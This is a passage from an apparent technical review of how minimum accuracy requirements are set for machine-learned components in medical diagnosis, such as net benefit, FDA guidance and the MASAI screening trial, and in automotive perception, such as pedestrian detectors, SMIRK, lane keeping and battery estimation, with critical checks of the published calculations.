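threshold = 1 ÷ (1 + B ÷ H)

If the benefit is 50 times the harm, the doctor should treat anyone whose probability of disease is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. If it is only four times the harm, the threshold is 20%.

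A test can help only if its result could move the patient's probability of disease across this threshold. The National Academies give the example of an exercise test that leaves the probability of disease at 98% after an abnormal result and 76% after a normal one. A doctor with a threshold of 20% would treat the patient either way, so the test's accuracy makes no difference, just as a detection error does no harm if the car would brake anyway.

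Pauker and Kassirer used this idea to work out when a test is worth doing, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Below a "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above a "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. The thresholds depend on the test's sensitivity and on its specificity, the share of healthy people whom it correctly clears. One minus the specificity is the false-positive rate. If the test itself does no harm, the thresholds are:

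testing = false-positive rate × H ÷ (false-positive rate × H + sensitivity × B)

test-treatment = specificity × H ÷ [specificity × H + (1 − sensitivity) × B]

When the benefit is 50 times the harm, a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is worth using only if the probability of disease is between 0.2% and 15%.

### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin turned this reasoning into a score in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They wanted to compare prediction models by their clinical consequences, using only the data on which researchers test them. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, write the score as:

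net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

Prevalence is the share of tested people who have the disease. The weight w is the harm of a false alarm divided by the benefit of a caught case. Net benefit is measured in caught cases per person tested, so a net benefit of 0.07 is as good as catching seven cases per 100 people tested with no false alarms.

Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and catching a case is worth 50 times the harm of a needless referral, so w is 0.02. Referring nobody has a net benefit of zero. A test is better than that if:

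sensitivity × 0.01 > false-positive rate × 0.99 × 0.02

sensitivity ÷ false-positive rate > 1.98

This requirement is lenient because a test with 90% sensitivity could meet it while wrongly flagging up to 45% of healthy people. Among 10,000 people, the test would find 90 of the 100 cases and cause 4,500 needless referrals, which is the break-even point of 50 needless referrals per case found.

The minimum ratio changes quickly with the prevalence and the value of a caught case:

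| Prevalence | Caught case worth 10 needless referrals | Worth 50 | Worth 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| 1% | 9.9 | 1.98 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 1.9 | 0.38 | 0.10 |

If the disease is ten times rarer than in the example, the test with 90% sensitivity may flag only 4.5% of healthy people. A ratio below 1 means that referring everybody is better than referring nobody. The test then has to beat referring everybody, which misses no one:

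(1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity < (1 − prevalence) ÷ (prevalence × value of a caught case)

At a value of 50, a test with 90% specificity needs a sensitivity of at least 66% when prevalence is 5% and at least 93% when it is 20%. The main constraint therefore shifts from false alarms to misses as a disease becomes more common.

Vickers and colleagues show how much the weight matters with a hypothetical test for men who may need a prostate biopsy. One man in ten has a dangerous cancer, and the test has a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90%. For a doctor willing to do ten biopsies to find one such cancer, the threshold is 10% and w is 1/9. The test then has a net benefit of 0.03, while biopsying everyone has a net benefit of zero. For a doctor willing to do 20 biopsies, the test's net benefit is 0.035, but that of biopsying everyone is 0.053. So although the test misses 60% of dangerous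 cancers, it is better for the first doctor than biopsying everyone or no one, but worse than the second doctor's usual practice of biopsying everyone.

The weight is also easier to discuss than the β of an F-score. For example, of the two melanoma systems compared earlier, the one that refers more patients has the higher net benefit if catching one melanoma is worth more than avoiding about five needless referrals.

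*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) assesses 32 performance measures and recommends that researchers always report a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit. Some studies of learned models already do so, including *Validation of the Toronto recurrence inference using machine-learning*, which applies net benefit to a model that predicts whether liver cancer will return after a transplant.

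But the calculation is useful only if the threshold is well chosen. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* calculates the net benefit of predicting bleeding after a tonsil operation at thresholds from 5% to 20%. The paper justifies this range as above the usual bleeding rate of 0.8% to 3.5% and below the point where doing nothing would be unreasonable. The threshold should depend on the benefit and harm of the intervention, not on how common bleeding is. The paper mentions closer observation and drugs that reduce bleeding as possible interventions. Closer observation does so little harm that a threshold well below 5% could make sense for it.

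### Fixing the minimum before the study

A test with a sensitivity of 20% and a false-positive rate of 10% meets the requirement of 1.98, but few clinics would want it because it misses four cases in five. *Targeted test evaluation* (Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues, 2019) proposes that researchers set separate minimums for sensitivity and specificity before they start a study, because otherwise they can describe almost any result as promising. It cites an earlier survey of 126 accuracy studies, of which at most 11% justified their sample size.

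The researchers first describe who will take the test, where, and which other tests those patients get. They estimate how many of the patients have the disease and trace what happens after each possible result. Then they ask how many misses and how many false alarms would be acceptable among 100 patients.

The answers depend on the test's role. A triage test is used to decide who needs further testing. It could be useful even with a specificity of only 30% if its sensitivity were 99.9%, because it would spare 30% of healthy people the next test and miss one case in 1,000. An add-on test comes after the existing tests and often leads directly to treatment, so it generally needs a higher specificity. A replacement test should usually be at least as good as the old one on both measures.

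Korevaar and colleagues show the method on a study of children with sore throats. About 35% of them have a bacterial infection that needs antibiotics, and the others have a virus. The study tested simple rules that use symptoms to decide which children can get or go without antibiotics with no laboratory test. Its researchers took the minimum sensitivity from experts, who wanted to find at least 80% to 90% of infections. They chose 85%, which means about 30 correct prescriptions per 100 children. They also wanted to reduce prescriptions from at least 60 per 100 children to at most 40. That leaves ten for the 65 children without the infection:

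minimum specificity = 1 − 10 ÷ 65 = 85%

None of the rules passed. One exceeded 85% on both measures, but its confidence intervals extended below the limit. To avoid such an unclear result, the researchers could have calculated the sample size in advance. If the true sensitivity is 92%, it takes 179 infected children to show that it is above 85%. Since 35% of the children are infected, the study needs 179 ÷ 0.35, or about 511 children. (The paper prints a multiplication sign here, but its total is right.)

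The arithmetic is sound, but the two inputs are opinions. In another survey that Korevaar and colleagues cite, 67 of 84 paediatricians were willing to miss no more than 5% of these infections. That limit implies a minimum sensitivity of 95%, which would use 33 of the 40 prescriptions and raise the minimum specificity to about 90%. No rule could meet the original requirement, and this one would be even harder to meet.

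A decision tree can make the weighing more explicit. *Minimally acceptable criteria and required sample size for an accuracy study* uses one to trace what happens to pregnant women in England after each result of a prenatal test for sickle cell disease. Sometimes a group of experts agrees on the minimums instead. According to *Diagnostic accuracy of active pulmonary tuberculosis screening during detention admission*, a World Health Organization meeting in 2014 agreed on 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity for a tuberculosis screening test.

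For blood clots in the lungs, doctors have something closer to a safety target. Korevaar and colleagues report that it is now common to require that no more than 3% of patients with a negative triage result have a clot within three months. The figure comes from the failure rate after a negative result on pulmonary angiography, an X-ray examination of the lung's blood vessels. This limit translates directly into a sensitivity:

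prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ [prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − prevalence) × specificity] ≤ 3%

At a specificity of 40%, the test needs a sensitivity of 95% if one patient in five has a clot, but only 89% if one in ten does. As with GAMAB for cars, the limit keeps the new method no worse than an accepted one, but it does not show that the accepted one was good enough.

### What the FDA asks of AI devices

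The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including diagnostic software. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks manufacturers to set the criteria for success before a study begins and to give clinical reasons for their performance goals, for example from published research. Like the EU AI Act, the draft lets the manufacturer choose the numerical values of those goals.

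It is more specific about how to check the goals. Manufacturers should compare a goal with the lower end of the confidence interval, not with the measured value, and report results separately for different groups of patients, clinics and types of equipment. They should also examine images that the software rejects as too poor to judge, because some of these may just be difficult cases. If a device rejects 10 of 100 ill patients and detects 81 of the other 90, its sensitivity is 90% if the rejected patients are excluded and 81% if they count as misses.

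*FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that the FDA had made finalizing the draft a top priority for the next 12 months. In August, the FDA (2026) also asked for views on how to evaluate devices based on generative AI before they go on sale. A minimum sensitivity is harder to define for these devices because a written report can be partly right.

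Vickers and colleagues disagree with the emphasis on confidence intervals. In their view, someone choosing between two reasonable options should take the one with the higher expected benefit, even if the difference is not statistically significant. If one bus route has taken 30 minutes on average and another 35, the first is the better choice. This is good advice for a doctor who must choose today, but a regulator can also wait for more data. Because a bad device may stay in clinics for years, the FDA can reasonably demand stronger evidence.

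### Two devices that screen for eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and several learned components check photographs of the eye for this damage. One of them, IDx-DR, gives its result without a specialist. It either refers the patient to an eye professional or recommends another screening in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018). In a trial with more than 900 adults, it had a sensitivity of 87.3% and a specificity of 89.5%, and the University of Iowa (2018) reported that it exceeded the goals set in advance.

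Repeat screening affects the requirement because a miss may delay diagnosis by only a year. If misses in successive years were independent, the software would miss 1.6% of patients twice in a row. The real share is probably higher, because the software screens the same eyes each year and may miss some of them every time, as a network does with the No Entry signs it never recognizes.

In the FDA record that Innolitics (2022) republishes, the acceptance criterion for a 2022 version of IDx-DR is equivalence to the previous version, so the first device's accuracy became the standard for a later one. According to Innolitics, another device, AEYE-DS, had to exceed 82% sensitivity and 87% specificity, and it achieved 93.0% and 91.4%. These percentages match correct results for 53 of 57 patients with the disease and 370 of 405 without it. Because only 57 patients had the disease, the true sensitivity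 could be as low as 83%, just above the goal.

A device that only just met the goals would miss about 10 of the 57 patients and correctly clear 352 of the 405 healthy people. By the net benefit formula, referring everyone would be better than using such a device if a miss were more than 34 times as bad as a needless referral. At the measured accuracy, with four misses and 370 people cleared, a miss would have to be more than 92 times as bad. Someone who considers a miss 50 times as bad should therefore reject a device that just meets the goals but accept one as accurate as AEYE-DS was in its trial.

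In one analysis, the specificity fell slightly below its goal. According to Innolitics's summary, the submission said this posed no risk because the device would not miss patients with the disease. But if needless referrals did no harm, the best policy would be to refer everyone without using the device.

### A trial that counted the missed cancers

All these calculations predict what will happen to patients, which a randomized trial can measure. The Swedish MASAI trial, reported by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram. Lund University explains that in the AI group, the software's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read it,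 and the software also marked suspicious areas for them.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that did not detect them, either before the next screening or within two years. The screening missed some of these cancers, and others grew afterwards. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in this rate.

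| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI method passed because 1.18 is below 1.20. The trial did not establish that AI reduces the rate, since the interval also includes an increase of 18%. The difference was about 11 cancers among 53,000 women in each group, but ecancer reported that AI reduces breast cancer diagnoses in the following years by 12%.

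The rise in sensitivity is statistically clearer but harder to interpret. In the trial, sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of that number and the interval cancers. The published rates imply about 338 cancers found at screening with AI and 262 without, which agrees with the 29% increase that ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports from an earlier analysis. Even if interval cancers had not fallen, the 76 extra cancers found at screening would have raised sensitivity from 73.8% to 78.4%. Finding them helps patients only if earlier treatment improves the outcome, and some might never have caused harm. It is reassuring that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75, compared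 with 89), although the trial reports this difference only descriptively.

Setting the margin at 20% meant deciding that about one additional interval cancer per 2,800 women was a tolerable harm. In return, radiologists had 44% less reading to do, according to ICT&health. Someone who cares only about missed cancers might want a smaller margin, which would have required an even larger trial.

The trial tested the whole screening process, so nobody had to derive a minimum sensitivity for the software. Its evidence is stronger than a calculation from assumed benefits and harms, but it does not show how accurate another product must be, or whether this one would work as well with other radiologists. The result also came out in January 2026, more than three years after the last woman joined, and manufacturers may update their software several times in that period. Trials of this size make sense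 for national screening programmes, but developers of most other devices will need a calculated minimum and a smaller study to check it.

### The same software with different clinicians

In MASAI, one radiologist still read the mammograms that the software scored as low risk. Suppose that in normal double reading, 8% of all cancers are missed by the first radiologist and caught by the second. If the software wrongly sends 10% of cancers to a single reader, and these are typical cancers, screening misses an extra 0.8% of all cancers. If they are harder to see than most, and a second reader would have caught 30% of them after the first missed them, screening misses an extra 3%. Software that made the diagnosis alone and wrongly cleared the same 10% would miss all of them. The permitted miss rate therefore depends on whether a radiologist reads the mammogram after the software, and on how many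 of the software's missed cancers that radiologist would find.

Software that marks suspicious areas helps only if the radiologist acts on the marks. For example, suppose radiologists find 74% of cancers unaided, and the software marks 60% of the cancers they miss. Sensitivity rises to 82% if they act on half of these marks, but only to about 76% if they act on one in ten.

Radiologists may have good reason to ignore marks. If eight in 1,000 women have cancer, software that marks 90% of cancers and 5% of healthy women produces about seven correct marks and 50 false ones. Reducing the false marks could raise the combined sensitivity of radiologist and software more than raising the software's own sensitivity would, if radiologists came to trust the marks more. But radiologists who rely too much on the software may dismiss a real cancer because it has no mark.

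For this reason, the FDA distinguishes the device's performance alone from that of the "human-AI team". When software helps clinicians read medical images, the main evidence is usually a reader study, in which researchers compare how well clinicians do with and without it. A reader study takes much less time than a trial like MASAI, but it measures diagnoses, not patient outcomes. If the study contains far more cancers than normal screening does, a larger share of the software's marks will be correct, and readers may trust them more than they would in practice.

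### Whose valuation of harm

Every minimum in this section depends on someone's view of how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Vickers and colleagues leave this judgment to the doctor, often after a discussion with the patient. A young parent may want a biopsy at a low risk of cancer, while an older patient who dislikes invasive procedures may accept one only at a high risk. For a prostate biopsy, Vickers and colleagues consider a risk threshold above 20% unreasonable, and one below 2% or 3% hard to justify because the procedure is painful and can lead to sepsis.

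Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, put the patient's values into the formula. For a drug that prevents a future illness, the risk above which a patient should take it is:

threshold = weight of side effects × risk of side effects ÷ share of illness prevented

Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks and causes serious side effects in 1% of patients. The heart attack risk above which a patient would take the drug is 10% if they consider both outcomes equally bad, and 20% if they consider the side effects twice as bad. A drug that prevents 20% of heart attacks halves both thresholds. The required accuracy of a model that predicts heart attacks can therefore change when a better drug becomes available, even if the model and the patients stay the same.

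Djulbegovic and colleagues also acknowledge that doctors have made little use of the threshold model, because its thresholds often seem implausibly far from the ones people use in practice. One explanation is that people do not weigh outcomes by probability as the model assumes. Another is that researchers have applied the model to the wrong problems or left out the patient's values. If the first explanation is right, a minimum sensitivity derived from the model may not match what patients want, however carefully researchers estimate the benefits and harms.

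In the examples above, patients had little visible influence. Researchers and experts chose the minimums for sore throats, and patients' views do not appear in the published records of the eye devices. Korevaar and colleagues suggest including patients or their advocates in some cases. The argument for doing so more often is strong, because patients suffer most of the harm from a missed case, while the clinic bears much of the cost of a needless referral. Developers could also publish the range of weights for which their device is better than referring everyone or no one, so that others can apply their own values.

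A device with a fixed threshold cannot suit every patient. In its draft, the FDA allows for devices with adjustable settings and asks manufacturers to report performance at each setting. Alternatively, the software can report a probability and let the doctor and patient decide. The probability then has to be correct, which sensitivity and specificity at one threshold do not guarantee. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing all of a model's predictions by ten. The model would rank patients in the same order, but a man with a 40% risk of dangerous cancer would hear that his risk was 4% and would probably decline the biopsy.

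## Case reports and interviews: how engineers set the numbers

Medical researchers often take a minimum sensitivity from a panel of experts. Vehicle engineers could calculate more of their requirements, because they can start from stopping distances and crash targets. A few teams have published their requirements for a particular component, along with their reasons. They calculated some of the numbers but took others from judgement, earlier documents or what the model could already do.

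### A pedestrian at a crossing

In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) start with a rule that the whole car must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing, and derive requirements for the detector from it. When the car is 50 metres away, the detector must find everyone who is on the crossing or within a metre of it. It may miss a person in at most one image out of five, and it must place each person within 50 centimetres of their true position.

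The 50 metres is a stopping distance. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that the car drives at up to 60 km/h and loses about 20 km/h per second when it brakes comfortably on a damp road. These assumptions give only half that distance:

60 km/h ÷ 20 km/h per second = 3 seconds

16.7 m/s × 3 s ÷ 2 = 25 metres

A car travelling at 60 km/h would cover 50 metres in three seconds if it did not brake at all. The mistake is on the safe side, because it leaves 1.5 seconds for the car to react. But the assumed braking is nearly twice as hard as the emergency braking in Salay and colleagues' stopped-car example. A car braking at the comfortable rate in that example, 2 metres per second squared, takes 69 metres to stop from 60 km/h, so its detector would have to find pedestrians well before the 50-metre point.

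The limit allows one miss in five images because the software that receives the detections ignores changes that last a single image, and because the car's computer may be too slow to find every object in every image. The first reason explains why an isolated miss does no harm, but neither explains why the limit is one in five instead of one in three. The 50-centimetre margin is a judgement about how much is enough for a pedestrian.

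Gauerhof and colleagues then trained a detector on public street videos. Its average miss rate was 29%, and 47% for fully visible people who appeared 50 to 75 pixels tall. Neither figure shows whether the detector meets the requirements, which set no limit on this kind of average. Most people in the videos were much closer than 50 metres, and the researchers lacked the software to check the rule about five images.

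### An accuracy of 93%

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), a widely used guide to safety cases, takes examples from the crossing study. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The guide describes how to build one for a learned component in six stages, from defining the component's role to testing it inside the finished system.

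The first two stages deal with requirements. Engineers start from the safety requirements for the whole system, including the tolerable risk, which other experts or regulators must supply. They decide what the component has to do, allowing for any backup systems and people who check its output, and then translate that task into measurable properties of the model. Experts review the result, or engineers simulate a system that only just meets the requirements and check whether it is safe.

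AMLAS gives examples of translating system safety requirements into component requirements, but no formula. In one example, the component must identify any person in a defined area "with an accuracy of at least 0.93". Hawkins and colleagues cite the crossing study for these examples, but the 93% figure does not appear in that study, and AMLAS does not derive it. Another example requires positions to be accurate to within five pixels, which is a larger error on the road when the person is further away.

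These numbers were meant only as illustrations, but one became a real requirement. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. Its radar finds objects ahead, and a neural network uses camera images to identify which are pedestrians. If the car is about to hit a pedestrian, SMIRK brakes as hard as it can.

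At a workshop, the team identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which is very dangerous, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which can be fatal too, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. The team then set these limits for objects that the car would reach in less than four seconds:

- an accuracy of 93% for pedestrians within 80 metres
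- a miss rate of at most 7% within 50 metres
- false alarms in at most 0.1% of images within 80 metres
- in 99% of sequences of five images, no pedestrian within 80 metres missed more than once
- positions within 50 centimetres
- at least ten images a second

Borg and colleagues took the 93% from the AMLAS example and then checked it empirically. They adapted the rules about sequences and positions from the crossing study. The four seconds came from an earlier braking system, and they confirmed that figure by calculating braking distances at different speeds.

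Numbers from different places do not necessarily fit together. If the network misses 7% of images independently, the chance of two or more misses in five images is:

1 − 0.93⁵ − 5 × 0.07 × 0.93⁴ = 4.2%

The rule for sequences allows only 1%, so the network could miss at most about 3.3% of images. But a network that missed every fifth image would satisfy the same rule with a miss rate of 20%. The meaning of the rule also changed when it moved from one system to the other. The crossing study's camera took 30 images a second, so one missed image left a gap a third as long as in SMIRK.

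The network may examine an object 40 times in four seconds, which makes the limit on false alarms less strict than it looks. If false alarms are independent and one is enough to trigger braking, SMIRK would brake for about 4% of the traffic cones, animals and other objects that it examines this many times. Reducing this to 1 in 1,000 would require a limit about 40 times stricter. A separate check in SMIRK rejects images unlike the training data, which should prevent some of these false alarms.

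Borg and colleagues also had to choose among trained versions of the network, which they scored with a formula. They report that this formula contained essential decisions about trade-offs, so the whole team had to agree on it. Even with careful requirements, a team could end up with an unsuitable network if the formula weighted misses and false alarms differently from the requirements.

### Keeping a car in its lane

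Unlike SMIRK's requirements, those in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) start from a tolerable number of crashes. The example is a car that steers itself along the middle of a motorway lane at 31 metres a second (112 km/h). It may leave its safe area at most once in 100 million hours. Shahbeigi and colleagues allow perception slightly less than half of that rate, 4.7 failures per billion hours, based on published failure rates for vehicle components.

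Next, they calculate how far off the car's estimated position may be. The lane is 3.7 metres wide and the car 1.8 metres, so a centred car has 95 centimetres on each side. After allowing for curves, they limit the sideways error to 66 centimetres. A larger error may last for at most 143 images, which is probably about 1.4 seconds, because another of their limits equates 94 images with 0.94 seconds.

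The hardest step is to turn this into an accuracy for single images. Shahbeigi and colleagues recognize that successive errors are related, so they assume that the probability of an error grows by 5% with each image. They require the probability of 143 errors in a row to stay below 6 in 10 billion, and conclude that the network may be wrong in at most 2.7% of images. They leave the full derivation to a later paper, but this formula reproduces their result:

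P(143 errors in a row) = product over t = 0, 1, ..., 142 of (p × 1.05^t)

With p = 0.027, the formula gives about 6 in 10 billion. However, its factors are supposed to be probabilities, and they exceed 1 from the 76th image onwards, reaching 28 by the last one. Capping the factors at 1 would allow p to be as high as 0.24, which would lower the required accuracy from 97.3% to 76%.

Shahbeigi and colleagues "balanced" the 97.3% against the car's other safeguards and against test results, and chose 88.9% instead. The corrected formula would permit 88.9% only if the assumed growth of 5% is right, and they give no measurements to support that assumption. How likely errors are to persist matters far more here than how often they occur. If each error instead has a fixed chance of repeating in the next image, raising the error rate from 2.7% to 11.1% makes a run of 143 errors about four times as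 likely, while raising the chance of repetition from 80% to 90% makes it 18 million times as likely.

The other requirements for the network have similar problems. The required recall of 91% and precision of 99.5% are still based on the error rate of 2.7%, even though the chosen accuracy permits 11.1%. The position requirement limits the mean squared error to "0.66 m", but squared error is measured in square metres. A limit of 0.66 square metres permits a typical error of 81 centimetres, more than the 66 centimetres from which the limit was derived.

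### How full is the battery?

An electric car has to estimate how much charge its battery holds. The estimate is never exactly right, so a requirement has to limit the size and direction of the error rather than a miss rate. In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) study a neural network that makes this estimate from voltage, current and temperature. They follow ISO/PAS 8800 and the older standard for electrical failures.

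Underestimating the battery's charge is the dangerous error because charging may then continue for too long. In the worst case, the battery overheats and releases gas into the passenger compartment. The team therefore adds a simple monitor that uses voltage and temperature to block dangerous estimates. The monitor misses some faults, such as estimates that get stuck at a plausible value, so the network itself must still avoid those.

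Skoglund and colleagues set no limit on the error, but the reasoning used for the braking car could provide one. Suppose the charger stops when the estimated charge reaches 90%. The battery is overcharged only if its true charge exceeds 100%, so the estimate can be up to 10 percentage points too low without causing overcharging. An estimate that is too high does not cause overcharging either, although the driver may run out of charge sooner than expected. Stopping at 95% would give the car more range but halve the tolerable underestimate to 5 percentage points.

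Skoglund and colleagues fixed single bits of the input data at 0 or 1 and measured how much the network's charge estimates changed. Faults in the voltage changed the estimates most, followed by current and then temperature. Their main measure, the root mean squared error, treats overestimates and underestimates alike. It also compares the estimates with those from undamaged data rather than with the true charge, so it shows how sensitive the network is to faults, not how accurate it is.

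The effect of a fault also depended on how full the battery was. One fault in the voltage mattered mainly below 44% charge, while one in the current mattered mainly above 73%. Overcharging begins when the battery is nearly full, so the fault in the current may be more dangerous. The experiments could not test this directly because the network's data came only from discharging batteries.

### Where the numbers came from

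| Number | Component | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Detection from 50 metres | Crossing detector | Calculated from assumed braking, with a mistake |
| At most one miss in five images | Crossing detector | Judgement about what later software tolerates and the computer can manage |
| Positions within 50 cm | Crossing detector, then SMIRK | Expert judgement |
| 93% accuracy | SMIRK | Copied from an example, then checked |
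| Detection from four seconds away | SMIRK | Taken from an earlier system, then checked against braking distances |
| Sideways error of 66 cm | Lane detector | Calculated from the size of the lane and car |
| 97.3% accuracy | Lane detector | Calculated from an assumed growth in errors |
| 88.9% accuracy | Lane detector | Chosen in view of test results and other safeguards |

The distances and times have better support than the error rates. Anyone can check a stopping distance from a few physical quantities. But the acceptable error rate depends on how errors cluster, how often they occur in dangerous situations, and what the rest of the car does, and none of these teams measured all three.

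Letting the model's performance influence a requirement is sometimes acceptable. Skoglund and colleagues explain that under ISO/PAS 8800, developers may have to adjust the requirements if the model cannot meet them. They can, for example, restrict where the car operates or add another sensor. But relaxing a limit without such a change makes the car more dangerous. For the lane detector, Shahbeigi and colleagues do not say how many of the additional errors the other safeguards would catch.

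### An argument that connects the car to the component

Salay and colleagues noticed a gap in published safety cases. One template for autonomous vehicles includes the claims that a fleet has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that a detector recognizes traffic lights in 87% of images that show them. The template doesn't connect the two numbers, so a reader cannot tell whether 87% is enough to meet the crash limit.

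Their own template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), supplies the connection. The stopped-car calculation is an example of it. Engineers build the argument as follows:

1. They set a limit on how often the component's errors may cause a crash.
2. They divide this limit among dangerous patterns. Each pattern combines a traffic situation with the sequences of errors that could cause a crash in it. They also keep a share for patterns that they have not thought of.
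3. For each pattern, they multiply the exposure, the chance of such a sequence and the chance that it ends in a crash. They must also show that no other sequence of errors could cause a crash in that situation.
4. They divide the chance of a dangerous sequence among conditions that affect perception, such as crowded scenes or rain.
5. For each condition, they use a formula to convert the chance of a sequence into an error rate per image.

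Engineers can measure this last error rate on a test set. Every step above it is mathematics, so a reader who disputes the conclusion can find the number or assumption responsible. Salay and colleagues suggest using different formulas in the last step for different conditions. Errors caused by rain might be independent from one image to the next, as the stopped-car calculation assumes, but a car with an unusually reflective surface may cause an error in every image.

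The share for unknown patterns is harder to justify. Salay and colleagues mention a US list of situations that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, which would leave 0.6% for everything else. These crashes involved human drivers, though, and an automated car may crash in situations that people handle easily. Salay and colleagues leave this share open in their own example.

ISCaP also limits how much work a new model causes. If developers retrain the detector, they measure its error rates again on the same test sets and recalculate the higher-level numbers that depend on them. The rest of the argument stays the same, provided that the new model's errors follow the same formula. That condition would fail if retraining lowered the miss rate in the stopped-car example from 3.8% to 3% of images, but the new detector missed every image of the same 3% of cars. Despite the lower miss rate,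 the vehicle would crash in 3% of approaches instead of about one in 80 million.

Changes elsewhere in the car can matter just as much. If an update made the tracking software drop a car after five misses in a row instead of nine, 10 misses, rather than 14, could cause a crash. At the original miss rate of 3.8%, the calculated number of crashes would be about 3,000 times higher.

### What engineers told interviewers

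*Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) reports on seven interviews with a total of 19 people from five companies about how they write requirements. The interviews took place between December 2021 and April 2022, and the participants included product owners, system architects and machine learning engineers. About nine in ten participants talked about breaking requirements down from the vehicle to its parts, and the subject came up in every interview.

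Some participants described a method close to a fault tree. One participant would start with a limit such as one collision in a billion hours, design an architecture that could meet it, and divide the limit among smaller and smaller parts. Another said that several algorithms and sensors look for the same pedestrian, so each has to meet only a reasonable requirement. As with the two sign detectors, this works only if the algorithms and sensors rarely miss the same person.

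Others thought that the usual method fails for automated driving because nobody can write down everything a car must do. One would start with a rough set of requirements and discover the rest by testing on real roads. This is a sensible way to find missing requirements, but it does not give a tolerable error rate. A team that adjusts its requirements after each test can also end up writing requirements that match what the car already does rather than what it needs to do.

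The participants had the most trouble with the last steps, from the function to the model and its training data. One could estimate roughly how accurate a function had to be, but not how precisely people had to label the images. Developers have to translate the requirement again at each step, and "it is easy for things to get lost somewhere". Another participant asked whether finding 99% of objects was good enough, and whether a recall of 100% would be acceptable with a precision of only 50%. Participants also described customers who specified an accuracy that was impossible to reach with the data they supplied.

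One participant warned that a small error in a learned component may stop the whole system from working properly, rather than make it slightly worse. Habibullah and colleagues conclude that a change to the model can drastically change other parts of the car. Engineers may also struggle to find out why a system misses its targets, because modules that each work as intended can still behave strangely in combination.

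The choice of measure can be as informal as the choice of number. According to *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024), developers use the measures they know best or have software for. Sahu and Carlan also show that adding difficult cases to a test set lowers a model's measured performance. A requirement such as 93% therefore needs a description of the test set, because the same model could pass on an easy set and fail on a hard one.

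### Gaps in the guidance

Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, reviewed the research on such requirements and found little systematic work on deriving them from the safety of the whole system. They write that AMLAS, which Hawkins helped to create, does not explain in detail how to write a good requirement or judge whether it is sufficient. They also found few practical ways to trace a requirement through repeated retraining. They suggest recording, for each link between a higher and a lower requirement, an argument for why meeting the lower one is enough to meet the higher one, which ISCaP does with probabilities.

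Their review also describes a problem with measuring high accuracy. In one experiment, people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and gave the same label only 81% of the time. Pedestrians are probably easier to label than web pages. But if even 3% of the labels in a test set are wrong, developers cannot use it to show that a network is right 97.3% of the time, because a perfect network would score only 97%.

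The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes another way to choose a target. Designers train the component on increasing amounts of data and plot how its accuracy improves. They then choose a target by weighing the cost of more data against the remaining errors and the cost of dealing with those errors elsewhere in the system. If quadrupling the data halves the error rate, reducing the lane detector's errors from 11.1% to 2.7% would take about 17 times as much data, and a second sensor might be cheaper.

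This approach accounts realistically for costs, but it can produce a safe target only if the designers also have a limit on total harm. Without one, they could decide that both the data and the second sensor are too expensive and accept the errors. The National Academies recommend different error rates for different scenarios, with the lowest rates where errors do the most harm. They also suggest that several teams write requirements independently and compare them. If one team had arrived at 97.3% for the lane detector and another at 76%, they would have had good reason to check the formula.

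The National Academies conclude that current learned components do not meet safety-critical standards, because their training favours common situations over rare ones. A better way to set requirements would show developers which rare situations need more data, though it would not make the components more accurate.

### What companies keep to themselves

None of the four components was a commercial product. SMIRK exists only in a simulator, and Borg and colleagues warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. The crossing study relied on public videos, the battery study used another team's published network, and the lane detector's requirements come without results from a particular network. Manufacturers may derive their numbers more carefully than these researchers did, or less carefully. The interviews do not show which, because participants could not reveal their target levels for confidentiality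 reasons.

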